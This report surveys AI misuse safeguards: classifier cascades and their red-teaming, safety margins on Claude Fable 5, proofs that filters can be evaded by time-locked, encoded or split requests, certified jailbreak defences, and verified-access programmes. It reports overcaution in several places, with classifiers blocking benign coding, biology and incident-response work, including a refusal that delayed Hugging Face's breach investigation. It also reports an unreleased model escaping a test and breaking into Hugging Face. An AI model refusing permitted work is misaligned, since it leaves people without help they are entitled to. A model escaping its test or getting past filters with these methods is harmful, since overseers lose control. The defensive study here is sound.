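The new design is clearly cheaper to run than the old one. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison overstates the improvement, because Cunningham and colleagues' own rebuild of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and two of the intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

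The gain in robustness is likely but less certain than the table suggests. Red-teamers made 198,000 attempts on the final system over about 1,736 hours and found one high-risk weakness, after 30 hours of work. At the first design's rate, that many attempts would have turned up three or four. If weaknesses turn up at random, the same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. The target questions, bounty rules and guarded models also changed between campaigns.

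Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends heavily on who is looking. Bounty hunters found none that got the two-stage cascade to answer all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty result for the final system therefore can't rule out that a better-equipped team would succeed.

### The safety margin on Claude Fable 5

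When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it guarded the model's cybersecurity abilities with the same combination of a probe and a classifier, but it was much more cautious about which requests it let through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier model.

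The margin also gives the company some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so a user who finds one may get only help with a harmless task. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor in this sense, including the one that preceded the model's temporary suspension that month. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more ordinary coding and debugging.

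The fallback to Claude Opus 4.8 made this wide margin less disruptive. Anthropic's own apps switched models automatically and notified the user. Developers using Fable 5 through its API had to opt in to the fallback; otherwise, they got a block with a stated reason. On cyber tasks that trigger the classifiers, Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5. An attacker who is caught can get only the help Opus 4.8 will give, so the fallback's safety depends on the limits of that model's abilities and on its safeguards.

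The system card reports that the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts on a benchmark where a model tries to exploit flaws in a web browser's code. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done a fair amount of work by then. In a harder test, an automated attacker could rewind the conversation after each block and break its task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of a set of short cyber tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The tasks were simple, and some were dual use, so the 5% completed with Fable 5 may not mean much. However, AISI's red-teamers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about offensive cyber work.

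### Loosening the biology classifier

The wide safety margin affected biology users most. At launch, Fable 5 passed almost every biology question to the weaker model, including questions about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic said it no longer trusted its older, narrower block on bioweapons questions, because the new model could do real scientific work and well-resourced attackers might want help with risky research. It chose to release the model early with a crude filter rather than delay the release to build a precise one.

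Two months later, Anthropic published *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help with everyday health questions, teaching and more clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little.

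A developer can reduce false positives by raising the classifier's threshold, which lets more harmful requests through, or by training a more accurate classifier, which can avoid this. Anthropic attributes the August change to a more accurate classifier and says it checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It published the 85% fall in fallbacks but not the corresponding change in harmful requests missed, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall came from greater accuracy and how much from a higher threshold.

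Classifiers seem to be getting more accurate. Anthropic kept a wide margin for cybersecurity on Fable 5.1, a later version, but the model's classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. They remained more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### The arithmetic of layers

How much an extra layer of defence helps depends on which attacks it stops. Suppose that two layers each miss 5% of attacks and that an attacker has to get past both. The chance that an attack succeeds is

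$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

The last term is the share of attacks missed by the first layer that the second layer also misses. If the two layers fail independently, this share is still 5%, and the pair misses 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25% of attacks. Out of 10,000 attacks, 500 get past the first layer and 25 get past both. If the attacks that get past the first layer nearly always get past the second too, the last term is close to 100% and the pair misses nearly 5% of attacks. Almost all of the 500 then succeed, because the second layer adds almost no protection.

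Most real pairs of layers will fall between fully independent and fully correlated. If each layer misses a share p of attacks and the correlation between their failures is ρ, the pair misses a share p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 5%, a modest correlation of 0.2 means the pair misses 1.2% of attacks, almost five times the 0.25% that independent layers would miss.

In a cascade, by contrast, the second stage checks only what the cheap first stage flags, so an attacker has to get past only one of the two. If each stage independently missed 5% of attacks, the cascade would miss 9.75%, which is worse than either stage alone. Cascades are meant to save money and block fewer honest users. Because the second stage can't catch what the first misses, Cunningham and colleagues set their first stage to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though most of what it flagged was harmless.

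### How far real layers fail together

Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer added, using a random sample of prompts from their red-teaming programme. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time against a model with no safety training. Refusal training lowered that to about 14%, adding a classifier on requests lowered it to 2%, and adding a second classifier on answers lowered it to 0.5%. The answer classifier missed about a quarter of the attacks that got past the other two layers. Testing whether the layers fail independently would also require knowing what share of all the attacks the answer classifier misses on its own. Refusal training added very little against these attackers, who had written their prompts to get round a guarded model.

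The best direct evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who ran several detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not used to train the classifiers. They compared how the detectors ranked the exchanges from least to most suspicious. The Haiku-based classifier's ranking agreed less with the probe's than with that of another, smaller classifier. Averaging the Haiku-based classifier's scores with the probe's also stopped more attacks than averaging them with the smaller classifier's, even though the probe used far less compute.

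So a developer gains more from a second detector that works differently than from another of the same kind. But some correlation remains. The probe learned from largely the same examples as the classifiers, so a kind of attack missing from those examples could get past both. The exchanges also came from people attacking earlier systems, whereas someone attacking the new pair would keep adjusting a prompt until it got past both at once.

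Self-assessment, a layer that Anthropic introduced in 2026, provides evidence of both overlap and independence. After each answer, Claude follows a short instruction to judge whether the conversation was harmful. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that on Fable 5 it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Those figures measure agreement between two detectors, so they mostly show overlap. But since June, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed. One possible weakness is that the same model answers the request and judges the conversation, so a prompt that misleads it about the request could also mislead it about the conversation.

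Estimates of real-world harm can rest on the same assumption of independence. Sharma and colleagues described a model in which an attacker needs help with many steps in a row and has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model only as an illustration, and the independence assumption would fail under a universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that works on one step is likely to work on the rest.

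An attacker who keeps trying can get past even a good pair of layers. With a 0.25% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 400 independent attempts. Account bans and monitoring help by limiting how many attempts a person gets.

A developer who wants to promise a miss rate for the whole system therefore has to attack the whole system and count the attacks that get through. Multiplying the error rates of the parts also leaves out faults in the software that connects them. During the bounty on Anthropic's original prototype, a programming error let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had correctly flagged an answer, so one report at first looked like a universal jailbreak.

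## What can and cannot be proved about safeguards

Red-teaming can expose a weak safeguard, but it cannot show that every untried attack would fail. A proof could rule out all attacks of a stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet. Computer scientists have proved some narrow guarantees for AI safeguards and proved that several broader ones are impossible, but no existing proof covers a deployed frontier model.

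### What a proof would need

An ideal guarantee would state that, whatever a user asks, the system blocks every answer in a forbidden set B and no answer outside it. To prove this, a developer would first have to define B exactly. A list of banned phrases is exact but easy to evade by rewording. "Text that would help someone make a weapon" is closer to what developers want to block, but whether a text helps depends on what the reader already knows, so nobody can specify that set exactly.

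Even an exact definition of what is forbidden may not be enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a perfect filter for a model that can produce any finite text exists if and only if the set of forbidden texts is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text belongs to the set. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but the set of programs that delete a file when run is not. A program might delete the file only after a calculation ends, and no algorithm can tell for every program whether its calculation will end. For a rule like this, any filter that blocks everything forbidden must also block infinitely many harmless texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about filters that check programs before an AI agent runs them.

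This result is less restrictive in practice than in theory. Real answers have a maximum length, so there are finitely many of them and a perfect filter exists in principle, although the proof gives no way to build it. Amer and colleagues also point out that infinitely many errors can still be very rare in ordinary use. Their theorem shows that no filter can enforce some rules perfectly, but it sets no minimum error rate.

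### Filters that are much faster than the model

Developers want filters to add little computation, so they usually give them far less computing power than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that, for some models, no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can reliably tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof assumes that a certain kind of cryptographic puzzle exists.

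The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. One kind uses repeated squaring. For example, the solver starts with 3, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 55, and repeats, which gives 9, 26, 16, 36 and so on. Someone who wants the thousandth result has to do a thousand squarings, unless they know that 55 is 5 × 11. The puzzle's maker can use those factors to calculate that the thousandth result is the same as the fourth, 36. Anyone can factor 55, but real puzzles use numbers too large to factor.

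In the proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside such a puzzle and makes the result look like an ordinary prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the request, but the filter does not. The filter can't distinguish the locked request from the random variation found in any set of prompts, so it can't block the harmful prompts without also blocking harmless ones.

More precisely, let M be a model that spends time proportional to t on each token, G a source of varied innocent prompts, and λ a number that sets the size of the puzzle. The theorem states that there are a modified model M′ and a source of attack prompts G′, which runs about as fast as G, with three properties:

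1. For every request m in a given set of harmful requests, M′ responds to the disguised prompt G′(m) almost exactly as M would respond to m.
2. On innocent prompts from G, M′ almost always behaves exactly like M.
3. For some constant ε between 0 and 1, every filter F whose running time grows more slowly than t^ε satisfies

$$\left|\Pr[F\text{ blocks }G'(m)]-\Pr[F\text{ blocks }G]\right|\le \lambda^{-c}$$

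for some constant c greater than 0. As λ grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the filter blocks harmful and innocent prompts at nearly the same rate.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that nobody can shortcut the repeated squaring without knowing the factors. No one has proved this, but decades of experience with cryptography support it. A quantum computer could break this kind of puzzle, though cryptographers have recently built other puzzles that may resist quantum computers.

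A bigger limitation is that M′ is contrived. It searches every prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and follows the instructions it finds. Ball and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a 2016 attack on the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, in which thieves used a supposedly theoretical flaw to steal over $60 million. This is a good reason not to trust a filter on a model of unknown origin, but a weaker argument about a frontier developer's own model, which the developer has no reason to train to solve such puzzles.

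The theorem also doesn't cover filters as strong as the model. Ball and colleagues exclude these because anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would then have to ask whether the filter was safe. But a developer that trusts its model and worries about its users could run a second copy as a filter, if it were willing to pay for the computing. Read literally, the theorem doesn't even cover a filter that always uses 1% of the model's computing, because 1% of t eventually exceeds t^ε. It therefore gives no minimum size for a real classifier.

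The first theorem does not apply to filters that check outputs, but Ball and colleagues proved a second one that does. For every model, there are a modified version and a definition of harm for which no efficient filter can tell the modified model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones, even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The filter sees both the prompt and the answer, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes. The theorem concerns harm that is hard to recognise, such as a damaging consequence buried in a business plan. It does not rule out a filter that catches answers an expert could easily recognise as dangerous.

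Encoded answers are a more practical problem. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved that a filter that reads only the model's answers must either allow everything or block everything if a user can have the model encode its answers in an arbitrary code the filter doesn't know. They acknowledge that the proof does not apply to filters that also read the request. Anthropic's exchange classifier is one such filter.

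Finally, the model can check itself. A model that can decode a hidden request can also refuse it, which is why Ball and colleagues conclude that intelligence cannot be separated from judgement. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) similarly argues for checking a model's internal states, which external filters cannot access. Refusal training, self-assessment and probes all draw on the model's own processing, so the theorem doesn't rule them out, but it doesn't show that they work either.

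### Harmless answers that add up

All these filters judge one request or answer at a time, so even a filter that judges each one correctly can let forbidden information through. For example, a chatbot might be forbidden to reveal the murderer in a detective novel. In three separate conversations, a reader asks which characters were out at midnight, which are left-handed, and which stood to inherit. Each answer names several characters, but only the murderer appears in all three.

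Glukhov and colleagues generalised this. They wrote a forbidden text w as

$$w=S(e_1,e_2,\ldots,e_n)$$

where each e is a harmless piece and S is the way the pieces fit together. The filter sees the pieces in separate conversations, while the user may keep S to themselves. A developer could try to ban the pieces too, but most of them also belong to harmless texts, and the smallest pieces are single letters. No rule applied to single messages can therefore block every forbidden whole and leave the model useful.

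The danger is limited, however, because the user has to know S. Someone who can ask for a recipe letter by letter already has the recipe. The argument is most worrying when the pieces are large enough to teach the user something but small enough to look innocent. Such pieces probably help trained people most, since they know which ones to ask for. Glukhov and colleagues recommended borrowing access controls and user monitoring from computer security. A developer that can link one person's conversations has a chance of seeing what the pieces add up to.

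In a follow-up, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, proposed measuring how much an attacker learns instead of whether any single answer breaks a rule. If p is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer to a forbidden question before the conversations and p′ is the confidence afterwards, the leakage is

$$p'\log\frac{p'}{p}$$

With natural logarithms, a rise in the attacker's confidence in an answer from 0.1 to 0.9 counts as a leak of 1.98, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 counts as only 0.02, because the attacker still doesn't know the answer. In tests of small models on hazardous biology questions, splitting up the questions leaked about twice as much information as a standard automated jailbreak and triggered fewer flags.

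Developers can provably limit this leakage, but doing so makes the system less useful to honest users. One method is to withhold answers at random. Suppose a single answer could leak up to 1 unit, leaks add up, and the developer will accept a total of 0.1 over 100 questions. Each question may then leak only 0.001 on average, so the system can answer just one in 1,000. Honest users whose questions fall under the rule also get answers to only one in 1,000. Glukhov and colleagues also proved a limit on usefulness for every method that bounds leakage in this way. This limit is most restrictive when honest and malicious users want to know the same things, as they often do with dual-use knowledge.

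### Certified defences

Other researchers prove that a defence withstands every attack of one limited kind. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) does this for attacks that add tokens to a harmful request. Its method, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

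For example, a quiz app's filter flags "Tell me answer nine" but misses "Tell me answer nine purple ladder soup". Erase-and-check deletes the last word, then the last two, then the last three. The third deletion leaves the original request, which the filter would catch whatever the three added words were.

If the filter flags the plain request, erase-and-check is guaranteed to flag it with any addition up to the chosen length. Kumar and colleagues built a filter on Llama 2 that caught 92% of harmful test requests without additions, so they could certify the same rate against additions up to that length without running any attacks. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the method still passed 97% of harmless prompts.

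The number of checks the filter needs depends on where the added tokens can be. To allow for 20 added tokens in a 100-token prompt, it needs 21 checks if they all come at the end, about 2,000 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt, and more than 10²⁰ if they can be scattered.

The guarantee doesn't cover rephrased requests. A player might write, "My answer sheet has a gap after number eight. What goes there?", but no deletion turns this into the forbidden sentence. Kumar and colleagues left the problem of changes to the request itself for future work.

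A defence called SmoothLLM makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and refuses if at least half the copies fail to produce a harmful answer. If each copy fails with probability α, the defence works with probability

$$\sum_{j=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{N-j}$$

With ten copies, the defence succeeds 99.4% of the time if α is 80%, but only 15% of the time if α is 30%. Voting therefore helps only if the random changes usually break the attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formally states SmoothLLM's certificate, which assumes that an attack always fails once at least k characters of the added text have changed.

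*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) found that this assumption rarely holds. On two small models, attacks became gradually less successful as more characters were changed. One fitted curve puts the success rate at about 4% after six changes, levelling off at 1.3%. The paper replaces the assumption with a measured failure rate. This makes the certificate more realistic, but it now depends on which attacks and models have been measured, and on the attacker not adapting to the defence.

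Work from 2026 has similar limits. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites each altered copy of a prompt into normal text before the model sees it. Its theorem guarantees that the vote across copies succeeds 99% of the time if the model refuses about 98% of the time per copy with ten copies, or 65% with 100. The theorem does not guarantee that rate for a new attack. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) classifies random fragments of a prompt to certify that its decision will hold if an attacker edits a limited number of tokens. Smaller fragments are more likely to miss the attacker's edits, but they are harder to classify correctly.

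Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested attacks outside these limits. They ran 100 jailbreak prompts on six open models, all written in fluent language with no string of nonsense to remove. The attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time on average without a defence, 13.16% with erase-and-check and 15.17% with SmoothLLM. These results don't contradict the proofs, because the prompts didn't meet the proofs' conditions. The choice of model mattered much more than the defence, since four of the six models refused every prompt without one.

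Pratap and colleagues also tried a conversation monitor whose stopping rule is provably optimal in one sense, if messages look more suspicious on average once an attack begins. That condition failed when the attacks were spread over four innocent-looking messages, and the monitor missed 87.9% of the successful attacks.

### The guarantees that remain possible

Exact guarantees are still possible for some actions. Amer and colleagues proved that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on listed actions if it sees everything an AI agent does and can stop each step. A developer could use such a monitor to keep an agent running on the developer's own servers from connecting to unapproved addresses. The monitor would not stop a person from reading a dangerous answer and acting on it elsewhere.

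For answers, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate for a described pattern of use and a described adversary. The statement has to describe the adversary because a low average error rate can hide a large risk. If a share α of uses are attacks, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each success causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. (α and λ have new meanings here.) With invented numbers, if one use in a million is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success costs $1 billion, the expected loss is $10 per use, even though only one use in 100 million is a successful attack. Developers have to estimate σ from tests.

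A guarantee can also be economic, stating the resources a successful attack would take. Proofs in much of cryptography show that breaking a code would take more computing than an attacker has, as long as some mathematical problem is as hard as it seems. Safety classifiers aren't based on such a problem, so a developer can only report how many hours or dollars skilled people needed to break one, and lower the figure when someone does it with less.

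## Dual-use requests and access for verified users

Even a classifier that judged every text correctly would have no information about who sent it. With a client's permission, penetration testers break into its network to find weak points before criminals do. Like criminals, they look for flaws, write code that exploits them and move from one machine to the next. Biology has similar overlaps. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, as Anthropic points out, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

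Honest users can explain what they are doing, but an attacker can type the same explanation. A system that judges only the text will therefore refuse some honest users, help some attackers, or both. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes checking the user as well as the request. Anthropic and OpenAI now both do this for cybersecurity and biology.

### Four categories of cyber work

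When Anthropic put Fable 5 back online after its suspension, it published a list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block. Anthropic sorts requests into four categories by how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing | Block until Anthropic can limit it to known good users |
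| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw | Allow, apart from false positives |

Defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as hiding a program from antivirus software. Anthropic acknowledges this but still blocks these techniques because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks. In the high-risk category, Anthropic says, legitimate work differs from an attack only in who is doing it and with whose authority. A more accurate classifier can't supply that information, so Anthropic can open this category only to people it has verified.

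### Comparing a model with its rivals

Searching software for vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit, falls into two of the four categories. Anthropic considers the search low-risk if other models or tools can already find the flaw, and high-risk if other widely available models can't easily find it. The reasoning is that attackers gain little from help they can get elsewhere, while defenders can only fix flaws they know about.

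Anthropic made this comparison in June 2026 for a reported jailbreak of Fable 5 and found that many less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. A test like this is only fair if every model starts with the same information, because a flaw is much easier to find when you know which file to search. It should also count how many runs each model needs, because a model that finds a flaw on its first run is more useful to an attacker than one that needs a hundred.

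The result of the comparison also changes over time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. A jailbroken model that found the flaw in December 2021, the month it became public, would have given attackers something new, but the same model would give them nothing today because every scanner detects it.

A rule that limits only how much each company adds to what is already available permits more as other models improve. Suppose the best public model succeeds at some offensive task 40% of the time, and three companies in turn each release a model 5 percentage points better than the best one available. Each can truthfully say that it added little, but the public now has a model that succeeds 55% of the time. Companies could refuse to go beyond their rivals, but the success rate would stay at 40% only until one less cautious company or one open-weight release raised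 it for everyone. The rule therefore can't support a guarantee about what attackers are able to do.

Anthropic doesn't apply the rule everywhere. Fable 5 blocks the automatic writing of exploits, although every model in the June test, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration in the report. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version allowed searches for vulnerabilities but still sent requests for exploit writing, penetration testing and the scanning of compiled programs to weaker Opus models. A fixed ban on exploits is harder to justify by comparison with other models, but it doesn't loosen every time a rival releases a new one.

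### How a security firm gets access

Trusted access means fewer restrictions for users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. As of December 2026, a penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access goes through five steps:

1. An administrator applies online with the firm's legal name, address and registration number, and a government photo ID. Anthropic may also ask for a live selfie.
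2. The firm shows that it really does this work, for example with an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm can instead show that it has existed for a year, advertises its testing services, employs two certified testers and has done a recent job.
3. The firm attests to its own security, including background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing.
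4. Anthropic reviews the application. It aims to take two weeks but has been slower because of high demand.
5. The administrator switches access on for members of the team named in the application, up to 75 people.

The firm can then use Mythos 5.2 and several other models to write exploits and run authorised tests on its own systems. To test a customer's systems, it needs a further approval, normally on the condition that the firm's staff operate the model and the customer sees only the finished report. Some uses stay off limits in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage, and the biology safeguards stay on.

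Anthropic requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can look for misuse, and by default its staff can review conversations that an automated system has flagged. However, organisations that already have a data retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme internally with nothing retained, so Anthropic has no record to search afterwards. A planned alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would store the data on the customer's own cloud systems, and by default the customer would do any human review. That should help a company catch a rogue employee, but it offers much less protection if the company itself is misusing the model.

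### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI started its programme as a pilot alongside an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* described it as a framework based on identity and trust. The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of cybersecurity products, and has two tiers, Blue and Red. The table compares the current terms OpenAI lists for these tiers with Anthropic's.

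| Tier | Who can apply | Main checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, multi-factor login | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users each | The five steps above | Penetration testing, exploit writing |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users each | In-depth review with the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids |
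| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Review of the organisation and its planned use | Fewer refusals on the Astra models, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |

In April 2026 OpenAI was clearly more open than Anthropic. TestingCatalog reported that OpenAI was extending its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) put the number of organisations getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview at about 40. The two companies' approaches have since become more similar, and Anthropic is now more open to individuals. An independent researcher with Defense Access can use Mythos 5.2 for defensive work, while OpenAI keeps standard safeguards on GPT-6.2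 Astra for everyone outside Daybreak Red.

The programmes also differ in what a verified user gets. Fable and Mythos are the same model, so a Mythos account gives access to abilities that classifiers block for Fable users. OpenAI relaxes refusals on its ordinary models and also trains specialised cyber models. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval in addition to Daybreak Red. Approved users must turn on the reduced refusals, so the standard safeguards stay in place during unrelated work.

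For either company, test results for the public safeguards don't apply to verified users. Testing how well Fable's classifiers resist jailbreaks doesn't measure the risk from a Mythos user who doesn't need a jailbreak. Any guarantee about that user has to depend on the identity checks, the remaining safeguards and the monitoring.

### Access for biologists

Biologists have waited longer for access at Anthropic. The company's Life Sciences Verification Program, set up with the US government, gives professionals access to Mythos with more permissive biology safeguards. By late August 2026, it had enrolled only its first participants.

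OpenAI again has two levels of access. Under *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, vetted organisations can use the company's ordinary models for life science work after they describe themselves and their projects. A specialised model for more advanced research has been available worldwide to eligible organisations since September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

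### Wybitul's more general design

Both companies built their programmes around a few broad tiers. Wybitul proposes a finer system, in which experts divide a field into many categories of knowledge and attach a suitable check to each. In a biology example, basic knowledge is open to all, gene-editing protocols require an identity check, and questions about the surface proteins of viruses require a biosafety certificate. As the model writes an answer, the system identifies its category and checks whether the user has the right credential. If the user doesn't, the system can refuse and name the missing credential. In doubtful cases, it can instead answer and keep a more detailed log.

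The system could use classifiers to sort the answers. Wybitul also suggests storing each kind of sensitive knowledge in its own part of the model, which the system would monitor for activation. An attacker who kept that part from activating would also lose the knowledge in it. Wybitul had not tested this idea, but Roland and colleagues later used removable modules to separate knowledge this way in small models.

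Wybitul argues that access controls can only benefit honest users if a developer asks for verification only where it would otherwise refuse. He also argues that asking for verification on grey-zone questions that the developer now answers freely would make it harder for an attacker to assemble a forbidden answer from innocent-looking pieces, because the attacker would need credentials to get those pieces.

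The second change would inconvenience people who can ask freely today. Wybitul used Anthropic's published data on how people use Claude to estimate that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. For a virologist, though, that might be nearly every question. The first claim holds for honest users, but safety suffers if attackers can pass the checks too. Wybitul's assumption that developers can make the checks strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries needs testing.

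### Stolen accounts and insiders

An attacker who steals a verified account doesn't have to pass any check. OpenAI and Anthropic both try to make theft harder. OpenAI requires individuals to own a hardware key, a small device that holds a login credential nobody can copy. In Anthropic's Defense Access, API keys, the passwords that programs use, expire after seven days, so a thief can't use an old one found in leaked code. Defense Access will stop accepting API keys on 15 December 2026. These measures help much less if the thief controls a computer where the real user has logged in.

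The identity check can fail too. After correcting a technical problem in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. In its notice, OpenAI didn't say how many accounts lost access or what went wrong, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone got access who shouldn't have.

Insiders are a harder problem, because an identity check shows who people are but not what they intend. If n people have access and each has a small, independent chance q of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is

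$$1-(1-q)^n$$

As a hypothetical example, if 200 firms each had 75 approved users and one in 10,000 users would misuse the access, the chance of at least one case among the 15,000 users would be about 78%. Background checks lower the rate of misuse and caps lower the number of users, but a programme that aims to reach most defenders has to let that number grow. Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users for Defense Access, and on its Team plan every user in an approved organisation gets it. People who intend harm also have a reason to apply, so the rate of misuse may be higher among applicants than in the profession as a whole.

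Verification attaches a name to a request. Wybitul expects simple identity checks, which cost under $2 per user, to work mainly as a deterrent and as a record for investigators. They may deter a security professional with a career to lose, but are unlikely to deter someone using a stolen identity or an agent whose government protects them. Anthropic also seems to have governments in mind. It says in the October 2026 version of its *Cyber Verification Program* that it considers whether someone could compel an organisation to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious with firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

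### Who is left out

A stricter check excludes more honest people along with the attackers. Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and neither company lets individuals apply for its offensive tiers. Wybitul notes that certificates aren't available everywhere and suggests manual approval for researchers who cannot get one.

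Private companies make most of the decisions about who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI gave a small group of organisations full access to Astra's cyber abilities but declined to name them. It also reported that OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. OpenAI therefore vets the same organisations it hopes to sell to, although under its terms a purchase doesn't guarantee access.

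Access has widened during 2026. Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic first shared Mythos Preview, began with about 50 participants and added 150 organisations in June, including power, water and healthcare companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Defenders can also benefit without direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software and the use of Mythos 5 to power Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. The tool seems a sensible way to reach small organisations, since a customer who gets only a list of fixes has less to misuse than one who can prompt the model.

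### What over-blocking costs defenders

Security professionals complain that safeguards interfere with ordinary work. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, about new settings in a common program for managing code. Anthropic's own documents suggest that such cases aren't rare. Anthropic classes malware analysis as benign in its list for Fable 5, but warns on its October help page that the classifiers may interrupt this work for users without verified access.

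Refusing legitimate security requests does the most harm during an attack. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) recounts what happened in July 2026 after an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, delayed the company's response. Bianco argues that most organisations couldn't have made that switch, while attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco recommends that security teams track how often models refuse them and keep an alternative ready.

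Bianco writes for Talos, the security research arm of Cisco, which sells security products, and one incident doesn't show how common the problem is. But the incident still counts against the safeguard, because Anthropic classes incident response as benign and an attacker could have used a freely available model to do the same work.

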